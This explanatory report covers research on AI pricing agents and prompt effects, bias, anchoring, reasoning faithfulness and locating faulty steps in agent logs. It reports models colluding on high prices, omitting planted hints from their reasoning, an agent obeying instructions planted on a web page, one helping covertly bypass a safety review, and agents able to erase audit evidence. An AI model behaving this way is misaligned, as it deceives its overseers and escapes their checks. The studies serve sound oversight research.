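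The prompts differ by a couple of sentences, so this comparison can't show which phrase caused the difference in price. It also can't show which prompt is better for business. When a P1 agent competed against a P2 agent, it still charged more but earned less. The better prompt for a shop can therefore depend on its competitor's prompt, which the owner can't read.

### Testing the price-war explanation

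The researchers tested one possible explanation, that P2 gave the agents a useful fact about demand, by asking new agents whether a lower price than a competitor's typically sells more. All 20 answers with each prompt were yes, so the P1 agents could already supply the fact that P2 spelled out.

The researchers then searched the 88,419 sentences of plans in the agents' notes. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of the 239 came from P1 agents. This suggested that P1 agents kept prices high to avoid retaliation, but the sentences might have accompanied the high prices without causing them.

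Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by about 4 cents on average. When they instead inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor, the price fell by about 4 cents.

Both tests also erased some of the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price. But the erasure was the same in both, and the prices moved in opposite directions, so the inserted sentences must have had an effect. Fish and colleagues conclude that concern about price wars is one factor. They do not know what in the model's training produced that concern.

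### The same prompts on newer models

GPT-4 is now long out of date, but in February 2026 the researchers ran P1 another 21 times on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Prices were still high, with an average of $1.79 and a median of $1.72. The researchers report no matching runs with P2, so it is unclear whether the wording still matters as much on that model.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again produced clearly higher prices than P2, but the whole range was lower than with GPT-4. About 76% of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of the P2 runs, and the average P2 price was below the competitive price. A business that moved the P2 prompt unchanged from GPT-4 to DeepSeek would have gone from charging more than the competitive price to charging less.

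The effects of explicit warnings are just as hard to predict. Garra added one to the prompt, and it reduced the high prices without eliminating them. Making the agents expect to pay damages for overcharging worked better, bringing P1 prices close to the competitive level. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices well below the competitive level, to between $1.03 and $1.05, barely above cost. The two experiments used different models and wording, so it is hard to say why the warnings had such different effects. An owner who added such a line as a legal precaution could lose almost the whole margin.

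### How a name changes an offer

A prompt usually leaves room for details about the customer, and these can affect prices too. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) tested one of the smallest such details, a person's name. In some prompts, the user wants to buy a bicycle, a car or a house from a named person and asks how much to offer first. The researchers used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women. They put each name into 42 prompts, including some about hiring, sports and elections, and ran every combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers from their main model, a version of GPT-4.

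These are the average offers for the bicycle:

| Seller's name suggests | No details | With make, model and year | With a $500 valuation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | $226 | $351 | $396 |
| White woman | $81 | $332 | $394 |
| Black man | $86 | $340 | $394 |
| Black woman | $61 | $336 | $393 |

When the prompt gave no details, a white man's name brought an offer almost four times as high as a Black woman's. Adding a valuation to the prompt removed almost all of the difference.

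Details without a price were less reliable at reducing the gap between offers. When the prompt didn't describe the house, the average offers to Black and white sellers were within 1% of each other. When it included the size and location, the average offer to white sellers was about $27,000 higher. In some answers, GPT-4 stated that it assumed the white seller lived in a more expensive neighborhood. Adding a $500,000 estimate from a property website cut the difference to about $260.

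That model is outdated, and results from newer ones differ. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the first name and the pronouns. All four recommended more for men. For the same requests, the average difference was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915, about ten times as much, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

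Other researchers have found that changing the name in a prompt has almost no effect. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by Fish and several colleagues, tested six models with 36 user names on a choice between money now and more money later. Race made no significant difference for any model, and gender made a small difference only for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes work by Vohra and Ravikiran, who compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank the applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

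In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a shop's quote. They asked Jev, a model that chooses among listed options instead of writing text, for an opening price for a car buyer. Across 125 names, the average prices for six demographic groups were within $11 of each other, at about $29,500. But the request described the buyer in detail and listed ten prices between $28,750 and $30,895. Given the bicycle results, it is unsurprising that a name made little difference when the request contained so many numbers.

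The print shop's assistant has a price list and a markup rule, so a customer's name alone probably has little effect on most quotes. The name is more likely to affect the quote for an unusual job that the price list doesn't cover.

### Numbers that pull the answer toward them

The bicycle's valuation is an anchor, a number that pulls estimates toward it. An anchor helps when it is relevant, but irrelevant numbers can also shift estimates. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev that someone had rolled two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter. The average sentence was about 6.3 months after a roll of 2 and 6.8 months after a roll of 12.

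Current language models also anchor, to very different degrees. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an anchoring effect of 9.6 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. More capable models don't always anchor less, since the effect was smaller for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, at 21.3, than for Opus 5. Earlier findings also conflict. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), one group of researchers found less anchoring in larger models and in those that write reasoning text, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the number.

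Anchors matter most to a business when customers haggle. In negotiations between models, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) instructed the seller to use anchoring and found that models that write reasoning text were less susceptible. When the café agent Mona sold 300 coffees at a round price, the first figure anyone typed may have strongly influenced that price.

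An owner checking for mistakes can accidentally anchor a model by including a number in the request. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) had models count errors, sometimes with a number in the request. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models gave counts close to that number, whether or not it was right. Two Gemini models were less affected but tended to count too few errors. Someone who asks a model to find "the two or three mistakes" in last month's quotes may get two or three, even if there are more or fewer.

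The order of a list can affect which option a model chooses. In one test, Jev had to choose between two safety programs, and it picked the better one 99.6% of the time when it came second but 65.6% when it came first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found the opposite tendency in AI shopping agents, which strongly favored items near the top of a list. The paper also measures the effect of a marketing phrase by the extra price it can offset. If an agent were as likely to choose a $52 mug labeled "bestseller" as the same mug without the label at $50, the word would be worth $2.

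### Why rereading the prompt doesn't help

An owner who proofreads a prompt looks for statements that are false, unclear or contradictory. The reminder in P2 that lower prices sell more is true and clear, and the model could already state this without being reminded, so proofreading would not reveal that the sentence might change prices.

A sentence's effect can also depend on how strongly the model already favors an answer, which the owner can't tell from the prompt. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while less confident models gave way even when they were right.

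Even an instruction with a well-understood purpose can fail. Fish and colleagues changed P2 to say that profit now is better than profit later. In economic theory this should lower prices, because a firm that cares less about the future has less to lose from a price war. The average price hardly moved, from $1.689 to $1.685, but the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future at all may have led the model to write more about it.

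### Simulated markets, averages and changing models

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market is simple and that they tested only one length of run. The market has two sellers, fixed costs and customers modeled by a formula, and it leaves out most of what happens in a real shop, such as old emails and requests for favors. Their results are good evidence that wording can change prices, but the size of the change would probably differ in a print shop.

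Averages are also little help in explaining a single quote. Suppose the print shop's assistant quotes too low 35% of the time with the words "stay competitive" in its prompt and 5% of the time without them. The phrase accounts for most of the low quotes, so the owner has a good reason to delete it. But about one in seven of those low quotes would have happened anyway, and the $412 quote could be one of them.

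The experimenter's own choices can also affect the conclusion. To demonstrate this, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran a single anchoring test in 2,430 versions, varying the model, the system prompt and how the anchor appeared, among other things. An owner who tests one phrase on one kind of job has tried only one version, and another might lead to a different conclusion.

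A result can also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. All the models put more money into founders from elite universities. Facchini sent one of them, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026, and the extra investment shrank by about a fifth.

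A dated name like that one is supposed to refer to a fixed version. Facchini thinks OpenAI changed something about how it runs the model, such as its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, but the experiment can't confirm this. Facchini also couldn't repeat the test on the other three models from 2025. Their providers had retired two, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. To find out whether an old finding about its prompt still holds, a deployer has to keep the exact test and run it again, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

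## Experiments that compare a model's stated reasons with what moved its answer

Running a prompt dozens of times takes patience, so an owner who sees a strange quote will probably start by asking the assistant for a reason. The print shop's owner might type "Why did you quote $412?" and the assistant might answer that it gave a discount to a returning customer. This answer is plausible and may be true, but Andon Labs' agents gave equally plausible accounts of a pricing team and a shopping script that did not exist.

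Faithfulness is researchers' term for how closely a stated reason matches what moved the answer. It has little to do with whether the answer is right. An assistant could quote the correct $455 but describe a calculation it never did. It could also quote $412, which is wrong, and accurately report the old sample quote that misled it.

The timing of the reason also matters. Reasoning text that the model writes before its answer can influence that answer. If it contains "match the March quote", the model becomes much more likely to give the March price. An explanation requested afterwards can't have influenced the price. The model writes it from a conversation that already includes the $412, so it is likely to produce a plausible justification of that price, whether or not the justification describes what happened.

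### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up a model's real reason and compare it with the stated one. The hint experiment gets around this by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line claiming that a professor favors B.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
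4. Read the reasoning text in those cases and count how often it mentions that the hint played a part.

The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning text mentions the hint. If 60 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning text mentions the hint in 24 of those 60, the disclosure rate is 24 / 60 = 40%. The other 140 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected their answers.

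Chance can distort this figure. If 10 of the 60 answers would have switched without the hint, omitting it from those 10 explanations was accurate. The rate for the answers that the hint changed would then be 24 / 50 = 48%.

### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention the cues.

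Those models wrote out their steps only because the prompt asked for them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* repeated the experiment on two models trained to write long reasoning texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used six kinds of hint:

- someone's opinion about the answer
- an answer the model appeared to have given already
- a visual pattern that marked one option
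- the answer in the question's metadata
- grading code that gave the answer away
- information that the model apparently should not have had

When a hint had changed its answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning texts that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete. After further training that rewarded using hints, a model used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

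Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, making 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the answers given with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

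Models were least likely to acknowledge an apparent earlier answer (35.5%) or someone's opinion (53.9%). Young had expected them to be least open about metadata and grading code. The result is a problem for a shop, where the model's context is full of earlier quotes and customers' ideas of a fair price.

Deciding what counts as a mention is also harder than it sounds. The stated reasoning might include a rival's price and describe it as irrelevant, even though the final answer is exactly that price. Young judged the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the overall rates of mention differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Each question also ran only once per hint, so random variation may explain some of the changed answers.

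Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as a sign that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The count doesn't establish that, since final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, an owner who sees only the assistant's replies will miss most of the mentions, and one who gets a reasoning summary may miss some too.

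Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same happens with prices, an assistant that copies the right price from an old quote will seldom say so. The owner would find out only when costs changed and the old price became wrong.

Young's list doesn't include the hosted models that a shop is most likely to rent. Outsiders can't carry out the last step of the experiment on those models because they don't have the full reasoning text.

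### Contradictions without a planted hint

Results from multiple-choice questions with a planted hint may not carry over to other settings, such as a customer asking about business cards. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts for making reasoning text more faithful. The method gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set.

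In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting anything in the prompts. They asked for the same comparison in both directions, in separate conversations. For example, they asked whether one film came out later than another, and then whether the second came out later than the first. One answer should be yes and the other no. They wrote 4,834 such pairs, filtering out ambiguous ones beforehand, and collected ten answers to each question from each of 15 models.

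One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, giving the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those answers, the stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument could seem plausible on its own, and only someone who read both would notice that the standard had changed.

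Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one question than on the other, and its errors followed a general bias toward yes or toward no on that kind of question. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were far lower for models that write long reasoning: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing Claude to reason at much greater length raised its rate slightly, because it then made up reasons for answers it had earlier declined to give.

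The two percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet measure different things. Anthropic's 25% is a share of answers that a hint had already changed, while the 0.04% here is a share of all question pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to go wrong. This is why the model looks unreliable in Anthropic's experiment and almost perfect in this one. Neither figure is the chance that a particular explanation is false.

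Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models often favor an answer first and then justify it, but they haven't ruled out that the wording of a question changes which facts a model recalls. Either explanation could account for some models giving different release dates for the same film when the question was worded differently.

An owner can use this method without running an experiment by comparing the reasons the assistant gives for two similar quotes. If it justifies one discount by the size of the order, then refuses a discount on an equally large order because paper is expensive, at least one of those reasons is incomplete.

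### Explanations requested afterwards

Researchers can ask a model which words decided its answer, then test that explanation by removing those words and asking the question again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. It concluded that such explanations can't generally be trusted.

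Newer models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked for a decision and an explanation. One task was to predict whether an employee would soon leave a company, and another whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted the first model's decision on a slightly different profile, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers scored the explanations as follows:

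gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the gain is 30%. Across the 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to about 37%, so even the most helpful explanations left roughly two-thirds of the errors.

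Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A shop's AI assistant could likewise tell one customer that it never discounts rush jobs and then discount the next customer's.

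Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models were concealing bias, but mostly found that the models seemed to have trouble putting into words how they used the factors that mattered most. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two profiles differed in education, but no more likely if they differed in sex or race.

Asking a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, notes that such a request can make a model's predictions worse, and that the explanations can vary from run to run. An owner who adds "and explain your price" to the prompt would therefore need to check the prices again.

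Researchers disagree about whether a model's accounts of its own decisions contain anything an outsider couldn't work out. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some self-knowledge, because in their experiment a model's own explanations were more useful than explanations of the same decisions by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior. They also trained each model to predict the other's behavior, using the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own.

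Both results could be right, since one concerns free explanations from 18 models of many sizes and the other concerns yes-or-no predictions from two small models. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the conversations to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not taken part in them. It predicted the effects of the edits about as well as the models trained on their own behavior, and much better than the same models without that training. An owner who wants ideas about what caused the $412 might therefore learn as much by showing the log to a second, stronger model as by questioning the assistant.

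### Reporting how much each factor counts

A quote can depend on several things at once, such as the cost, the deadline and the customer's history. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether a model can report how much weight it gives to each. They invented 100 characters, each of whom shopped for one kind of product. Macbeth, for example, was looking for a condo. Every choice was between two options that differed in five attributes, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

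score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅

Each *a* is the value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and each *w* is a weight that the researchers drew at random between −100 and +100. If the weight on ceiling height were negative, Macbeth would prefer low ceilings.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and used those to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights. The models couldn't infer the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or from their own choices, because those weren't in the context.

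The table gives the correlation between the stated weights and the ones in use, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Who stated the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after practice at accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones, and 0.75 means about 56%. The highest correlation researchers have found for people is about 0.80. The practice also helped with new characters, for whom the models had only their own assumptions about what someone would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

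This is the best evidence that a model's account of its decisions can contain real information, but it doesn't show that the model gets that information by examining its own internal processes. Plunkett and colleagues say that training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the weights as a side effect, and they did not test this possibility.

A weight describes a tendency across many quotes, so it can't explain any one of them. An assistant that favors returning customers could still have taken the $412 from an old sample quote.

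### When the model needs its written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's reasoning text is worth reading even though it is an incomplete record. It says the text is informative partly because models tend to think out loud and partly because they have to on hard tasks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, are mainly interested in catching dangerous behavior.

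The second reason is that each token gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. To do more, it has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back in at the first layer. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the reasoning text at some point. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language, but they aren't guaranteed to.

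Models also write down things they don't strictly need to. Korbak and colleagues give the example of an agent that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote in its reasoning, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A similar line about a rival's price would give a deployer a strong lead on what moved the model's answer.

The argument helps an owner judge when to take reasoning text seriously. A current model could multiply 350 by 1.30 without writing anything down, so the text around that calculation may have had little effect on the price. A quote with a distance zone, three surcharges and a capped discount is more likely to depend on the written steps. If one of those steps contains a mistake and the final price contains the same mistake, the step probably caused the error in the price.

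Researchers can test this dependence by altering the reasoning text. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks. A deployer could do the same with a model whose reasoning it can read and edit.

Fewer and fewer tasks require a model to write out its steps. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that newer models solve harder problems without doing so, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

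### Treating a stated reason as a hypothesis

If the assistant says the price is $412 because of a returning-customer discount, the price should rise when the owner removes everything that shows the customer has bought before. If it stays at $412 over many runs, the stated reason was wrong. A reason like "I considered market conditions" is much less useful, because no particular change to the context would test it.

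Karvonen and colleagues show how well this can work. They found that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, misdescribed a short piece of code that picks a random number. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the code returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model said 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The code called its inputs "max" and "min". The researchers suspected that these names had misled the model, and when they changed them to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Another model helped with covertly bypassing a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a line in its prompt that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold", the kind of phrase a shop owner might write.

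An AI agent did these investigations for about $1 to $2 each, so a business could afford to investigate a quote that lost it $43.

An influence that a stated reason leaves out may still have affected the answer. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the customer's emails lowered the price, and that the assistant mentions such an influence 40% of the time when it is real and never when it isn't. If the reasoning text doesn't mention the emails, the chance that they mattered falls only to 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. With a disclosure rate of 90%, it would fall to about 9%. Most deployers don't know which of these rates is closer to their own assistant's.

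Even a reason that passes a test may be incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior and still expected many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or to miss something important. They used only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers when scoring other methods.

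## Studies of finding the faulty step in a log

An auditor can check the log in a minute to see whether the model received the customer's emails. If it didn't, rerunning the quote without them is a waste of time.

### What a log of the $412 quote contains

Suppose the print shop's software keeps a log, and the assistant has a tool that looks up what a job will cost. The log of the $412 quote might contain six steps:

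| Step | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Shop's software | The prompt, with the price list, markup rule, "stay competitive" and sample quotes; model version example-model-2026-04-23; temperature 1 |
| 2 | 10:02:11 | Customer | A request for a price on 2,000 folded flyers |
| 3 | 10:02:12 | Shop's software | Four past emails from the customer, one mentioning another shop's price of $415 |
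| 4 | 10:02:14 | Assistant | A call to the cost tool, with the paper, size and quantity |
| 5 | 10:02:14 | Cost tool | $350.00 |
| 6 | 10:02:17 | Assistant | "Your total comes to $412." |

The owner can learn a good deal from this without technical knowledge. The emails were in the context before the assistant wrote a price. The cost tool returned the right figure, so an out-of-date cost did not cause the error. The assistant never called a calculator, so it did any arithmetic on the markup itself.

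Step 6 is a single call to the model, and the log records only the text that went in and the text that came out. It therefore doesn't show why the assistant quoted $412. The quote looks like an attempt to beat the $415 in the email, but the log would contain the same entries if the assistant had adjusted one of the sample quotes and given the emails no weight.

Even this much requires storing the fetched text. If the entry for step 3 were only "four emails found", the owner would have to look up the emails again, and someone might have deleted them by then.

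### Recording standards and the skill they require

Many logging tools follow OpenTelemetry, a set of open standards for recording what software does. In OpenTelemetry, the record of one run is a trace, and each step, such as a call to a model or a tool, is a span. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover what happened during a run but not whether it was correct.

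*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a recorded step, with fields for the time, run identifier, model name, settings and output. The model's name ends in "latest" and the settings field is empty. The paper gives the dated version elsewhere, but someone with only the log could not tell which version produced the output or what temperature setting it used. A deployer should check these two fields in its own logs before it needs them.

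Popular tools for collecting and viewing such logs include LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), which presents its own tool as an alternative, reports that all of them require programming skill and some technical setup. Cloud services such as LangSmith also send the logged text to another company's servers, and at the print shop that text includes customers' emails. One builder Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted users as well as developers to be able to follow agents' messages step by step. For now, an owner who bought a finished assistant would probably have to ask the vendor to turn on logging and send a readable copy.

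The shop's software should write the log, and the assistant should have no permission to change it. By that standard, the notes that Claudius and Luna kept for themselves are not logs. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that can break its rules and then try to hide the evidence. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that occasional random audits can deter every type of agent in the model only under certain conditions, including that the evidence survives. If the agent can erase the evidence easily enough, heavier penalties alone don't guarantee detection. This result is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, but it supports keeping the log out of the assistant's control.

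### The decisive error

A log of six steps is easy to read, but an agent's log can run to hundreds, which makes the faulty step hard to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to test whether a language model can find it (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). The dataset contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. An algorithm assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, which people designed by hand.

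For each log, the task is to name the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Here τ is the run, and *Z* is 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction.

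*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the logs. The agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent fetched a table that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent made the decisive error by leaving that film out of the comparison. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six.

Three specialists in AI agents spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the logs, or roughly 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and discussed those until they agreed. To check a step, they often had to visit the websites an agent had visited and see whether it had missed the information or the information wasn't there.

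Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once. It named the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy in naming the step fell to nearly zero with every method.

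Giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the original task always helped it identify the agent at fault, but did not always help it find the faulty step. The print shop's owner knows the price should have been $455, so it makes sense to include that figure when asking a model to review the log.

GPT-4o was more useful across many logs than on any single log. For Magentic-One, all three ways of reading the logs correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An owner with thirty bad quotes may therefore learn more from the step a model most often marks as faulty than from its answer about a single quote.

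### Scores in 2026

Newer methods do much better. In Deng and colleagues' method, a model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, flags steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. The model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. With GLM-5.2 as the model, this method correctly identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the faulty step in 52.7%. When the same model only read each log from start to finish, it scored 62.5% and 17.9%.

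*FALAT* (2026) describes another method that follows the dependencies between steps. Its separate results for the two kinds of system are in the last row below. The GPT-4o rows are for tests that did not supply the correct answer.

| Method | Agent, automatically built systems | Step, automatically built systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
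| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Search along dependencies (2026) | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |

The logs of the automatically built systems have at most ten steps, so a random guess is right fairly often. GPT-4o did worse than random guessing when it read the whole log at once.

A model that names the right agent can also seem to understand a failure when it does not. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 6.90%, and concludes that a model often names the right agent for the wrong reason.

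Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators planted the errors and so knew where they were. On 300 of its logs, Deng and colleagues' method identified the right step 80.3% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 69.7% of the time by reading each log from start to finish. The same simple approach scored 17.9% on the older benchmark, so much of the difference must come from the logs. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or the labels may be more reliable.

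*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent logs from its tests on Who&When Pro because scores on them are already close to the maximum. Those high scores are encouraging for a shop with one AI assistant, but the errors in those logs are planted too.

*ReCast* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, TraceElephant, its method ranked the faulty step first in 35.69% of logs from one system and 27.04% from another. For the first system, the faulty step was among the method's top five in 78.04% of logs. A person who can check five steps by hand would therefore find the faulty step more often with that list than with a single answer.

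### Failures without a decisive step

The definition of a decisive error assumes that every failed run has one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked this on 596 failures by agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. They searched each run for a change to the company's database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) contained one. The share was nearly 40% for the airline and about 2% for the retailer. In the other failures, the agent stopped before finishing the job, while success was still possible.

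For a run like that, the usual convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on Naagarajan and Streif's data, but it did little better than chance on the 66 confirmed cases. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats such a rule. Several published methods still clearly beat it on other data.

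An agent can also get a price wrong by never looking up the cost, as Claudius did with the metal cubes. The log then contains no faulty lookup to find, so the reader has to notice that the lookup is missing.

### Finding every error

TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues, tests whether a reader can find every error in a log, not only the decisive one, and classify each one. The benchmark contains 148 logs in OpenTelemetry's format, from agents that did online research or fixed software. Four people with experience in software and debugging labelled the logs, taking 30 to 40 minutes per log, and found 841 errors. About 42% were badly formatted output or a failure to follow instructions, and many of the errors in the model's output had little effect. For example, one agent printed the first 20 characters of a project's file listing instead of its first 20 entries.

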